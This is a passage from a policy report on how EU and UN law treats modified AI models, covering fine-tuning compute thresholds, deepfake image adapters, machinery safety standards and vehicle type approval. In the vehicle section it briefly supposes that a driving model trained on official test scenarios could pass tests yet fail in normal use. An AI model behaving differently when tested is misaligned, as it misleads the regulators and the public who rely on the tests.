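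A lower threshold would not solve the problem. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation, because fine-tuning began to produce a statistically significant gain in general performance, of about 2%, at 14.4%. The proposal was for a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. For the 8-billion-weight model, the threshold would be 1.08 × 10^23 operations, still 225,000 times as many as fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes.

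To cover that job, the threshold would have to be below 0.00007% of the original computation. It would then also cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model for customer service or school maths. The amount of computation is a reasonable guide to how much general ability a modifier has added, but whether the modifier has damaged the safeguards depends far more on what the new data contains.

### Other ways around a computing threshold

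Similar problems affect the threshold of 10^25 operations above which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. Pistillo and Villalobos describe several ways to make a model more capable without a matching increase in training computation:

- Developers can train a model with help from an existing one, for instance on its outputs. This can reduce the computation needed by a factor of up to about ten.
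- They can enlarge a smaller trained model instead of starting again, which saves between 20% and 76%.
- They can let the model do more computation each time someone uses it. Using 100 to 1,000 times more at that stage usually allows about 100 times less in training.

These are rough estimates from experiments that were not designed to measure savings, but they show how a developer could match a model above the threshold while staying below it. If training a model from scratch would take 5 × 10^25 operations, a tenfold saving would reduce the total to 5 × 10^24, half the threshold.

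The Commission's guidelines close some of these gaps. A developer must count the computation behind any weights it merges, as well as the computation it used to generate private training data. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, and two fine-tuned versions each took another 6 × 10^23. Each version totals 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If the base counts once, merging the two versions brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, which is above it. This calculation matters only for very large models.

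A developer that trains a new model on the outputs of an older one does not have to count the computation used to train the older model toward the threshold. The Commission can still designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. This is better than trying to define every technique in advance, but the Commission first has to find out that the model is capable.

### Who is responsible below the line?

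The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must make sure a modified model complies when the change is below the high threshold for making the modifier a provider. Orrick takes this omission to imply that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make.

That could work when the original developer runs the fine-tuning service. The customer uploads data, and the developer adjusts the weights and keeps the modified model on its own servers. The developer can inspect the data, test the model and refuse to run it. The Commission notes that control over the weights may be important in deciding who has modified the model in such a case.

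The rules work badly for open-weight models. The developer usually does not know who has downloaded the weights or what they did with them. If the model is open-source and has no systemic risk, the developer is also exempt from documenting it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, so no one has to record how a small modification changed the model.

Suppose a software firm downloads a version of Llama-3.1 that someone else fine-tuned on maths problems, and builds a homework helper on it. Any safety results for the original model would be out of date, and the firm would learn this only by running its own tests on the fine-tuned version.

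The firm does have duties if its product is a high-risk system or falls under the transparency rules. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from another law firm, CMS, classes a company that fine-tunes a model modestly and sells the result as part of its own product as the provider of an AI system but not of a model. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become its provider. But a homework helper that doesn't grade pupils or decide which course they take would probably not be high-risk, so the AI Act wouldn't require the firm to run safety tests before selling it.

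### Adapters that depict real people

The clearest evidence of harm from modified models concerns fake images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) examined the descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, two model-sharing websites. It found almost 35,000 downloadable variants designed to produce images of particular real people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. Almost all (96%) targeted women, from international celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the descriptions signalled that the variants were intended for making sexual images.

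Download counts do not measure how many people used the variants or how many images they made. One person may have downloaded hundreds of variants, and some uses would have been innocent, but someone who downloads a variant once can use it to make thousands of images. The study also could not count variants that people shared privately or never published.

Many of the variants are LoRA adapters for the image models Stable Diffusion and Flux. According to Hawkins and colleagues, it can take as little as 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer to make one. If the computer's graphics processor can perform 10^14 operations a second and runs at half that speed, 15 minutes gives

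900 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 4.5 × 10^16 operations

The Commission's guidelines estimate that one image model with a billion weights took about 10^23 operations to train. A third of that is 3.3 × 10^22, roughly 740,000 times what the adapter needed, so the one-third rule does not affect these adapters. An adapter for a single person's face also makes the model more specialised, so it would be hard to argue that its maker has created a new general-purpose model.

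The AI Act's new ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images fits the problem better, but it may not cover adapters shared on their own. The ban applies to those who supply or use an AI system, and an adapter cannot produce anything by itself. An app with the adapter already installed would be much easier to bring under the ban. The Act also defines supply as part of a commercial activity, even when the product is free, so a hobbyist who uploads an adapter under a pseudonym may not meet the definition.

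The developer of the underlying image model may have a defence too. The ban covers a general-purpose generator only if it can produce the prohibited images without "significant technical modification". If adding an adapter counts as one, the developer is not responsible for what the combination produces. If it does not, because anyone can do it with a few clicks, developers of open image models would have to consider how their models behave with adapters that strangers made. The second reading would protect more people, but it would be hard to comply with, because a developer that removes sexual images from its own training data cannot stop others from adding them later.

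### Hosts, payments and the British offence

The companies that run the sharing websites are in a better position to act. They can remove thousands of files at once, and they depend on other businesses. However, they are not providers of the models they host, because the Commission treats the uploader as a model's provider.

In May 2025, Civitai's card payment processor stopped serving the site because it allowed explicit AI-generated content. Within days, Civitai banned all models and images that depicted real people, including harmless ones, and told users that the ban was a condition for continuing talks with other payment companies. The news site 404 Media reported in July that users had copied more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face.

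So a payment company achieved in a few days what no AI law had required. As a form of regulation, this had obvious weaknesses. Nobody had voted for the policy, the people whose models disappeared had no right of appeal, and the company could reverse it if it stopped worrying about its reputation. Removing files from one website also achieves little if another will host them, as the copies on Hugging Face show. Even so, a file harms fewer people when it is hard to find than when it is in a searchable catalogue.

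Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, uses criminal law against people who adapt AI models to create child sexual abuse material. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites the offence. Under the bill as introduced, anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a model optimised for this purpose could go to prison for up to five years.

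This offence depends on what the tool is for, not how much computing power went into it, so an adapter that took 15 minutes to make is as illegal as a model that took months. The offence applies before anyone has made an image, and it covers individuals with no commercial purpose, whom the AI Act largely does not regulate. It is deliberately narrow. It would not cover a general image model that can produce such material but that nobody optimised for it, or a merged model that gained the ability by accident, so those cases need rules for developers.

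### Possible duties for modifiers and developers

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with the wider problem of modified models. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. They could instead require the original developers to limit the risks of modification. Or they could leave regulation as it is, issue voluntary guidance and clarify when a modifier is liable for harm.

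Direct regulation puts the duty on the person who knows what changed. The difficulty is that there are so many modifiers, from individuals to large corporations, all over the world. Suppose 100,000 people each modify a model in a year, 1,000 of the changes create a serious risk, and testing each change costs €2,000. If everyone complies and the tests are perfect, the total cost is €200 million, or €200,000 for each dangerous change found. If half of the dangerous changes are deliberate and their makers ignore the law, the other modifiers spend €199 million to find the remaining 500, or almost €400,000 for each.

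These invented figures leave out the modifications that people would abandon because of the cost, mostly individuals and small firms. Many modifiers would also struggle to do the tests well. Williams and colleagues note that modifiers may not have enough access to the original model, or enough information about it, to identify what their changes have done.

Duties for the original developers avoid most of this cost because developers are far fewer and have more money and expertise. A developer that offers fine-tuning on its own servers could have to check the customer's data and test the result. Emergent misalignment shows that it would need to do both, since fine-tuning can have harmful effects on subjects unrelated to the data. For open weights, the developer has to act before publication, by testing how the model behaves after modification and withholding the weights if the risk is too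 high. Williams and colleagues warn that such duties could make developers too restrictive. The duties could also leave a regulator with no direct way to intervene when a developer's safeguards fail.

Liability law already covers some companies that modify AI models. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer. A firm that sells a badly fine-tuned medical model could therefore have to compensate an injured patient. But the Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which includes many shared adapters and merged models.

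Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both groups, together with rules that require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification. They would regulate modifiers directly only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense for the most capable models, whose developers can do the most to prevent serious misuse. It does less for the people depicted in deepfakes, because the image models behind many of the adapters are already public and their developers cannot recall them. Duties on the websites that host adapters would help those people sooner.

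The EU could also require firms that publish or sell a fine-tuned model to repeat a standard set of safety tests and publish the results next to those of the original, without treating these firms as model developers. Djuhera and colleagues' test is largely automatic, because one model answers the questions and another judges the answers, so a similar requirement might cost far less than the €2,000 in the example. Although this would not stop anyone who wanted an unsafe model, the maker of the homework helper would learn that the maths version gives unsafe answers more than twice as often as the original, and that a repair exists.

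## How does machinery law treat AI that moves things?

A fine-tuned detector can fall outside the AI Act's rules for models and still control a forklift's brakes. Machinery law then applies to it, along with the rest of the forklift. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers most machines with powered moving parts, from circular saws to warehouse robots, but not cars, aircraft or ships. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer and concern how the machine might harm people nearby, whatever software controls it.

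### Assessing the whole machine

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess the risks of the complete product. It must define how people will use the machine and how they could reasonably be expected to misuse it, identify the hazards, and estimate how likely and how severe an injury would be. If several machines work together as a unit, the assessment must cover their interactions. If a machine will learn or act with some autonomy, the assessment must also cover hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the ways the machine's behaviour is intended to change.

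The manufacturer must then reduce the risks in a fixed order. It must first remove hazards through the design or, where that is impossible, minimise them. It must then protect people from the remaining hazards with guards and protective devices, such as sensors that stop the machine. It may rely on information, such as warnings and advice on training, only after taking these steps, even if information alone would be cheaper. For the forklift, a lower top speed would come first, the automatic brake second and a sign telling pedestrians to keep clear last.

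Assessing the whole machine helps with faults that no single supplier caused, such as the mismatch between the brake supplier's low scores and the truck maker's high threshold. Machinery law makes the truck maker responsible for that combination, but the truck maker may struggle to find the problem if the supplier doesn't explain how the scores work.

### Rules for the control system

Under the technical requirements in Annex III, hardware faults, errors in the control system's logic, foreseeable human error and foreseeable tampering by outsiders must not lead to a hazardous situation. An AI model may therefore make mistakes, as long as the machine's design keeps them from becoming dangerous. Protective devices must also be designed so that the moving parts stop or stay still if a component is missing or broken.

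Additional rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct them. Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. For example, a robot that is allowed to learn quicker ways to stack boxes still couldn't raise its own speed limit near people.

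Other rules protect against corruption, which here means accidental or deliberate changes to software and data. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data that are critical for safety. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running and collect evidence of any intervention, authorised or not. If a brake depends on a detector, the detector's weights are presumably critical data, so machinery law covers them, at least inside the machine.

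Authorities may find those weights hard to inspect. They can demand source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance, but the Regulation defines source code as something humans can understand, and a file of millions of numbers doesn't fit that definition. Authorities would have to rely more on test results and on the manufacturer's general duty to supply documentation.

Vehicles that drive themselves around a site must also operate in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. A remote supervisor, where one is needed, may only start the vehicle, stop it or move it to a safe position. The vehicle's own control system must still perform the safety functions when it receives a remote command, so a supervisor's mistake shouldn't override the brakes.

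### How far a robot must stay from a person

Technical standards translate such requirements into measurements. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, describes a method called speed and separation monitoring. The international standards body ISO has since incorporated it into its main robot safety standard, ISO 10218:2025. Sensors track the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot must stop before the two can touch. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

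S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + allowances

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The system takes time t_r to react, and the robot then takes time t_s to stop, travelling a distance d_s as it does so. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metres per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot needs another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. Before allowances, this gives

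1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres

The person's movement accounts for most of the distance. The allowances cover how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds, and errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. In the next table, only the robot's speed changes, while the reaction time and braking rate stay the same.

| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Distance travelled while stopping | Minimum separation before allowances |
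|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.05 m | 0.58 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.20 m | 1.10 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.8 s | 0.80 m | 2.44 m |

None of these figures depends on how well an AI model plans the robot's movements. If the model chooses a bad route or the wrong box, a separate safety controller will still stop the robot when someone comes too close. The manufacturer has to show that the robot cannot exceed the assumed speed and that the sensors and brakes work, but not that the model makes good decisions. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, the safety controller lowers the probability that a failure causes harm without changing the probability of failure.

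The method still depends on detecting the person. If the sensor is a camera that uses AI to distinguish people from boxes, stopping again depends on an AI model. If boxes hide people from every sensor until they are 0.6 metres away, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second could just stop in time, before any allowances are added, but one moving at 1.0 metres per second could not. Slow image processing also increases the required distance, by 0.26 metres for every extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time at 1.0 metres per second.

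For robots that have to work within reach of people, ISO's specification allows a different method, which is to limit the force and pressure of any contact. These limits can make a bump from a robot arm tolerable, but a blade in the robot's gripper would still be dangerous.

### How reliable the stop must be

The robot also has to stop whenever the safety system signals it to. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, defines five performance levels. Each covers a range of average probabilities, per hour, of a dangerous failure, which is one that would keep the safety function from working when needed.

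| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| b | 3 × 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| c | 10^-6 to 3 × 10^-6 |
| d | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| e | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |

The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. For industrial robots, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 called by default for level d and a circuit in which no single fault disables the safety function. The 2025 edition sets levels for individual functions, and d remains typical for stops that protect people.

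A robot that runs for 4,000 hours a year at level d should have less than one dangerous failure every 250 years. The forklift detector in the earlier example missed 2% of the people who stepped into its path. If ten people an hour did so, it would miss an average of 0.2 an hour, which is 200,000 times the upper limit for level d. The comparison is rough, because the standard's probabilities mainly describe components that break, whereas a detector can miss someone while working as its maker intended. But such a large difference explains why a manufacturer would want to keep a learned model out of the stopping circuit.

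Testing alone is an impractical way to prove that such a model is reliable enough. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a manufacturer would need about three million hours of operation without any, such as 1,000 machines running for 3,000 hours each. After retraining the model, the manufacturer could not assume that the earlier results still applied.

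### Which AI needs an independent check

Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions, and a notified body must always assess the products in Part A of that list. Part A includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning, whether sold separately or built into a machine. If the component is built in, the notified body examines only that component, not the whole machine.

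The recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) justify this strictness on the grounds that such systems depend on data, are opaque, and can be autonomous and connected, all of which may make harm more likely or more severe. A manufacturer does not need a second assessment merely because it builds in a separately sold component that a notified body has already assessed.

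The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers most detectors, which learn only before sale and then keep fixed weights. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, because their behaviour still comes from learning and can be unpredictable. Intertek sells AI assurance services and would gain work from a broad interpretation. A recital supports a narrower interpretation by exempting software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that executes only certain programmed functions. A fixed detector can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour step by step, so it fits the first half of the exemption better than the second.

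For a forklift that uses a fixed AI model to detect people, the two interpretations lead to the following results.

| How the detector reaches the market | If fixed models count as self-evolving | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier sells it separately | Notified body required | Notified body required unless harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements |
| Truck maker builds it into its own truck | Notified body required for that system | Truck maker may assess it alone |

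The exception in the top right cell has little use because there are no harmonised standards on AI for machinery yet. The choice of interpretation therefore matters most for the truck maker that develops its own detector.

It also affects the AI requirements that the EU plans to add to machinery law. These will cover only AI that is high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product that needs an independent assessment. On the narrow interpretation, the truck maker's built-in detector could avoid both the notified body and the new requirements, so only the truck maker, which knows the detector best, would check it.

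The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that could settle this question in practice, though not in law. It has published four chapters, including one on corruption and control systems. As of 11 November 2026, the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions, according to the *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* by IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software to machine builders.

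### When a change creates a new manufacturer

Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part or machine, including a new conformity assessment. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. Unlike the Commission's test for modified AI models, this one has nothing to do with computing power. A modification is substantial if it meets all three of these conditions:

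- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The modification can be physical or digital. If a contractor installs software that doubles a robot's speed, and protecting people then requires a new light barrier connected to the safety controls, the contractor becomes the manufacturer. The third condition works less well for a change to an AI model. Suppose a contractor retrains the forklift's detector on poor footage, so that it misses more people. If restoring the old weights would solve the problem, the change may not require a new guard or protective device, and so may not be substantial. If the truck needs a second sensor connected to its brakes, the same retraining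 probably is substantial. Whether the contractor becomes the manufacturer would then depend less on how dangerous the change was than on how someone could fix it.

Importers and distributors face a stricter test. They are treated as the manufacturer if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the change requires no new protective measures.

### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act does not apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight,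 accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

Supporters of the change wanted to avoid double regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the example of a machine with a vision system that detects humans. Both regulations could have applied to it, and its manufacturer might have had to assess the AI component under one and the complete machine under the other. A document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly reports that industry received the Omnibus well because it aims to simplify compliance.

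The legal texts support this argument only in part. Both laws require manufacturers to assess risks, keep logs and protect systems against tampering, so some work would have overlapped. But the AI Act already let manufacturers of Section A products include its requirements in the assessment they carried out under product law, and a recital of the Omnibus describes the Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it. Machine makers would still have had to work with two sets of definitions, documents and standards. The amendment reduces that burden, but it shouldn't greatly reduce the safety work, because the delegated acts must reflect the same requirements.

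The trade unions object that the change leaves a gap in workers' protection until 2028. Ståhl and Romani's forklift story illustrates the unions' fear. The gap exists because the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all regulated products by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028, not because machinery moved to Section B. Makers of lifts and toys, which stayed in Section A, have until the same date.

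The move could leave machinery without equivalent rules. The AI Act's rules for lifts will take effect on 2 August 2028 without further legislation, but the corresponding rules for machinery will exist only if the Commission adopts the delegated acts in time and neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. The Omnibus doesn't provide for machinery to return to the AI Act if the Commission is late. EUROGIP also notes that the acts' effectiveness will depend on their precise content.

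Workers will have some protection in the meantime. From January 2027, Annex III will require the record of safety-related decisions that was missing in Ståhl and Romani's story, if the forklift's AI counts as self-evolving. But this record is "exclusively" for showing an authority that the machine complies, so it is unclear whether an injured worker could obtain it.

A second duty can also apply after a near miss. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine breaks the rules and endangers people must inform the authorities immediately, even if no one has been hurt. The AI Act places a similar duty on providers of high-risk systems that present a risk, separate from their duty to report serious incidents.

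The unions' objection is stronger on training data. Until the delegated acts apply, Annex III has no requirement on the quality of that data. A supplier could train a detector almost entirely on people in full view without breaking a specific rule, although the finished truck would still have to be safe. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards in the meantime, but these cannot replace the missing requirement. They are also late, according to the Omnibus. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, tells manufacturers that they must still assess risks against the current state of technology and could be liable if they ignore it.

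Some of the AI Act's protections may never return. The list of rules that the delegated acts must reflect leaves out Article 26, which would have required an employer to assign a trained person to oversee the system and to suspend its use if a risk appeared. It also leaves out Article 25, which would have required the brake supplier and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information the provider needs. The AI Act's fines don't apply either, and each member state sets its own penalties under the Machinery Regulation. National law can fill part of this gap, since the Regulation allows member states to protect workers who install or use machines. These omissions could last beyond 2028, so they give the unions a better argument than the delay does.

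### Harms without a collision

Machinery law mainly addresses physical injury, though Annex III also requires manufacturers to reduce psychological stress, including stress from working alongside a machine. The law does not cover discrimination, surveillance or lost wages. A warehouse robot can therefore comply fully with machinery law even if its cameras record how fast people work and the employer uses the results to decide whom to dismiss.

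The AI Act would still apply to that use from December 2027. The 2026 amendment removed only AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to, whereas AI that evaluates workers is high-risk because of its purpose. A robot that keeps stopping for a colleague in a wheelchair, so that she can't do her job, is a harder case because it doesn't injure her and isn't meant to evaluate her. The AI Act's high-risk requirements protect fundamental rights as well as safety, but the delegated acts will add only "health and safety requirements" to machinery law.

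### Robots without a single task

The Regulation defines machinery as linked parts "joined together for a specific application". This definition fits a robot that welds car doors better than a humanoid robot that follows spoken instructions. The humanoid's manufacturer could approve a short list of tasks, but it would still have to consider foreseeable misuse. If it approved almost any task, it would have to assess the hazards of almost any object the robot might pick up. Annex III also requires a self-evolving machine to stay within a defined task and movement space, which limits the range of tasks a self-evolving robot can lawfully perform.

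The usual protective measures also work less well. A robot that helps someone out of bed cannot stay 1.1 metres away. Cutting the power makes a robot arm safe, but a two-legged robot would fall over, possibly onto the person it was helping. The Regulation allows a machine to stop with its motors still powered if the stop is monitored and maintained. The two-legged robot could then stay upright, but the person's safety would depend on the robot's balancing software.

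The Regulation might not cover home robots. It excludes household appliances, such as washing machines, that fall under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment. It is unclear whether a humanoid robot that does the laundry counts as a household appliance.

### Machines that change overnight

Conformity assessment takes place before a machine goes on sale, but the manufacturer can later change the machine's behaviour with a software update. Under the Regulation's recitals, the original risk assessment should include updates the manufacturer already foresees. But a planned update is not a substantial modification, however much it changes the machine's behaviour, because the definition covers only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan.

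Suppose the truck maker states in its 2027 risk assessment that it will replace the detector's model every year. Nobody in 2027 can test the model it will install in 2029. If a notified body has certified the type of system, the manufacturer must report any change that may affect conformity. If the manufacturer did its own assessment of the truck, it also decides alone whether the new model is safe enough.

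Control systems must keep a log of each new version of the safety software for five years after its upload. An authority could therefore find out which version a truck was running when it had an accident. But a faulty update can reach the whole fleet before the first accident, unlike a worn brake, which endangers people around one truck.

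## How does vehicle type approval divide responsibility?

Carmakers also update whole fleets overnight, but the law controls them more tightly than it controls forklift makers. In the EU, a carmaker needs type approval from a public authority before it sells a new model, and is then responsible to that authority for every car it builds. The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, which covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and their trailers.

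### One manufacturer for the whole vehicle

A car contains parts and software from many suppliers, but the Regulation defines the manufacturer as the person responsible for all aspects of approval and production, whether or not it takes part in every stage of design and construction. A carmaker that buys its pedestrian detector from another company still answers to the authority when the detector fails. When a vehicle is built in stages, each firm is responsible for what it adds or changes. A workshop that turns an approved van into an ambulance is responsible for the modified parts, and the van's maker must tell the workshop about changes that may affect the approval.

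The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one member state. A designated laboratory, called a technical service, carries out the tests, and the authority issues a certificate that the other member states must accept. The manufacturer must then keep production in line with the approved type and issue a certificate of conformity for each car.

Separate market surveillance authorities check vehicles after they go on sale. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new motor vehicles it registered the year before, with a minimum of five. A country that registered 2.8 million would have to run at least 70 tests. These cover everything from exhaust fumes to tyres, so few have to involve driving software. The authorities' access to information may matter more, because they can demand software and algorithms, a broader power than the right to source code in machinery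 law. If a vehicle doesn't meet the rules, the manufacturer must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it and inform the authority that approved it.

Legislators wrote these checks after the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. The Regulation prohibits designs that make a car comply during tests but break the rules in normal use. A driving model trained heavily on the official test scenarios could have the same defect without anyone intending it, and the prohibition less clearly covers that case.

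### What the AI Act leaves to vehicle law

The AI Act lists vehicle legislation in Section B of Annex I, so its high-risk requirements apply to cars only indirectly. They do so through amendments to Regulation 2018/858 and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which sets vehicle safety requirements. Under these amendments, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules on AI safety components. Unlike the machinery amendment, they set no deadline.

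Many of the detailed rules come from the United Nations, whose vehicle forum in Geneva writes regulations that the EU, Japan, Britain and others apply. Approval under the UN regulations listed in Regulation 2019/2144 counts as EU type approval. Most countries in the forum don't have to follow the AI Act, so its requirements on training data will apply to cars only if the EU persuades the others to adopt them or adds rules of its own. Other parts of the AI Act still apply, such as the transparency rules for a chatbot in the dashboard.

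Three UN regulations deal with most of the software risk. The table shows where they and older vehicle rules reach.

| Layer | Main vehicle rule | What the manufacturer must control |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | UN Regulation 155 | Attacks through servers that communicate with the car |
| Weights | No separate rule | The model's effect on the car's safety |
| Modification | UN Regulation 156 | Software updates, including retrained models |
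| System | UN Regulation 185 | The whole automated driving system |
| Output | No separate rule | Planned movements, as part of driving |
| Actuation | UN Regulation 185 and rules on brakes and steering | What the car does on the road |

### Cybersecurity and software updates

UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to have a cybersecurity management system, meaning documented processes for finding, reducing and monitoring the risk of attack throughout a vehicle's life. An authority assesses these processes and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It then checks that the carmaker has applied them to each type of vehicle. The EU has required this for all new cars since July 2024.

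The manufacturer must also show how it manages risks from suppliers and service providers. Suppliers have no direct duty under the regulation, but a carmaker that cannot get the information it needs from them may not get approval, so it has a strong reason to require access in its contracts. The regulation covers cyberattacks rather than ordinary mistakes, so it does not apply if a supplier makes a car unsafe by training a detector on too few examples of cyclists.

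UN Regulation 156 applies the same approach to software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any approved system, adds or changes functions, or affects other systems needed for safe driving. If the update changes the basis of an approval, the manufacturer must ask the authority for an extension or a new approval. An identification number links the approved systems to the software versions they run, so an inspector can tell which version is in a car. The car must also remain safe if an over-the-air update fails partway through.

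This test suits fine-tuning better than the AI Act's one-third rule because it depends on how the update changes the car, not on how much computing power the update took. It also closes the gap that machinery law leaves for planned updates, since a carmaker must assess those too before releasing them. But the manufacturer makes the first judgement, and the effects of retraining are hard to predict. A new version of a detector may perform better on average but worse at detecting people in wheelchairs. If the manufacturer's tests do not include wheelchairs, the manufacturer may conclude in good faith that the authority does not need to review the update.

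### Automated driving under UN Regulation 185

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 covers systems that perform the entire driving task within defined conditions, such as motorways in dry weather. It includes systems that prompt a person to take over when those conditions end, and fully driverless vehicles. Lane keeping and other driver assistance stay under separate rules.

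A traditional vehicle regulation prescribes a test, such as stopping from a given speed within a given distance. The new regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and data from vehicles in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page in a database of vehicle rules, records the explanation Japan's representative gave the forum, which was that no list of tests could cover everything a car meets in traffic.

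The safety management system is the manufacturer's set of processes for designing, testing, releasing and monitoring the technology, and the authority audits it. The safety case is a structured argument that the particular system is safe enough, made up of claims, supporting arguments and evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a parallel UN text, calls the safety case that text's "center of gravity".

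Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car can stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead. The distance it needs is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the car's speed, t the time it takes to react and a its braking rate. If the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 6.8 metres at 30 kilometres per hour but 16.2 metres at 50. The claim is therefore false at the higher speed, however good the detector is. The manufacturer could still make it true by having the car slow down beside parked vans, and would then need evidence that the car recognises such places and does slow down.

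The manufacturer's evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation covers rare and dangerous situations cheaply, but only if the simulated sensors and pedestrians behave like real ones, so the manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible. The assessor also chooses confirmatory tests. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these can take place within, at the edge of or outside the conditions the system was designed for, and they may be virtual. If the car collides with something during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests, the manufacturer must analyse the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with the cause.

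### Who is a competent and careful driver?

The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than requiring it to match the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If human drivers in a city averaged four injury crashes per million miles and competent, careful ones averaged two, a system with three would be safer than average but would not meet the standard.

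The draft guidance lets manufacturers choose how to define the careful driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of one proposed passage, no approach is presumed better, and the manufacturer has to explain its choice. The parked van example shows how much can depend on that choice. The table uses the same braking rate and assumes that a person takes one second to react.

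| Driver | Speed | Reaction time | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 50 km/h | 0.3 s | 16.2 m |
| Person who keeps the same speed | 50 km/h | 1.0 s | 25.9 m |
| Person who slows down near the van | 20 km/h | 1.0 s | 7.5 m |

The automated car is much safer than the first person but more dangerous than the second, because its faster reactions do not make up for its speed. An authority that accepts the first comparison would approve a car that a careful driver would consider reckless on that street.

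Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has published one such comparison. Its researchers simulated real fatal crashes and compared the company's driving system with a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. The model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%. The model is a demanding standard for reactions, but Waymo built both the model and the driving system, and the number of crashes was small.

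### Reporting, and what the regulation leaves open

After approval, the manufacturer must still monitor how the system performs on the road and report significant safety events to the authorities. Each vehicle must also store data about automated driving. A fault that nobody foresaw in testing can then lead to a change to the safety case, an update or a recall.

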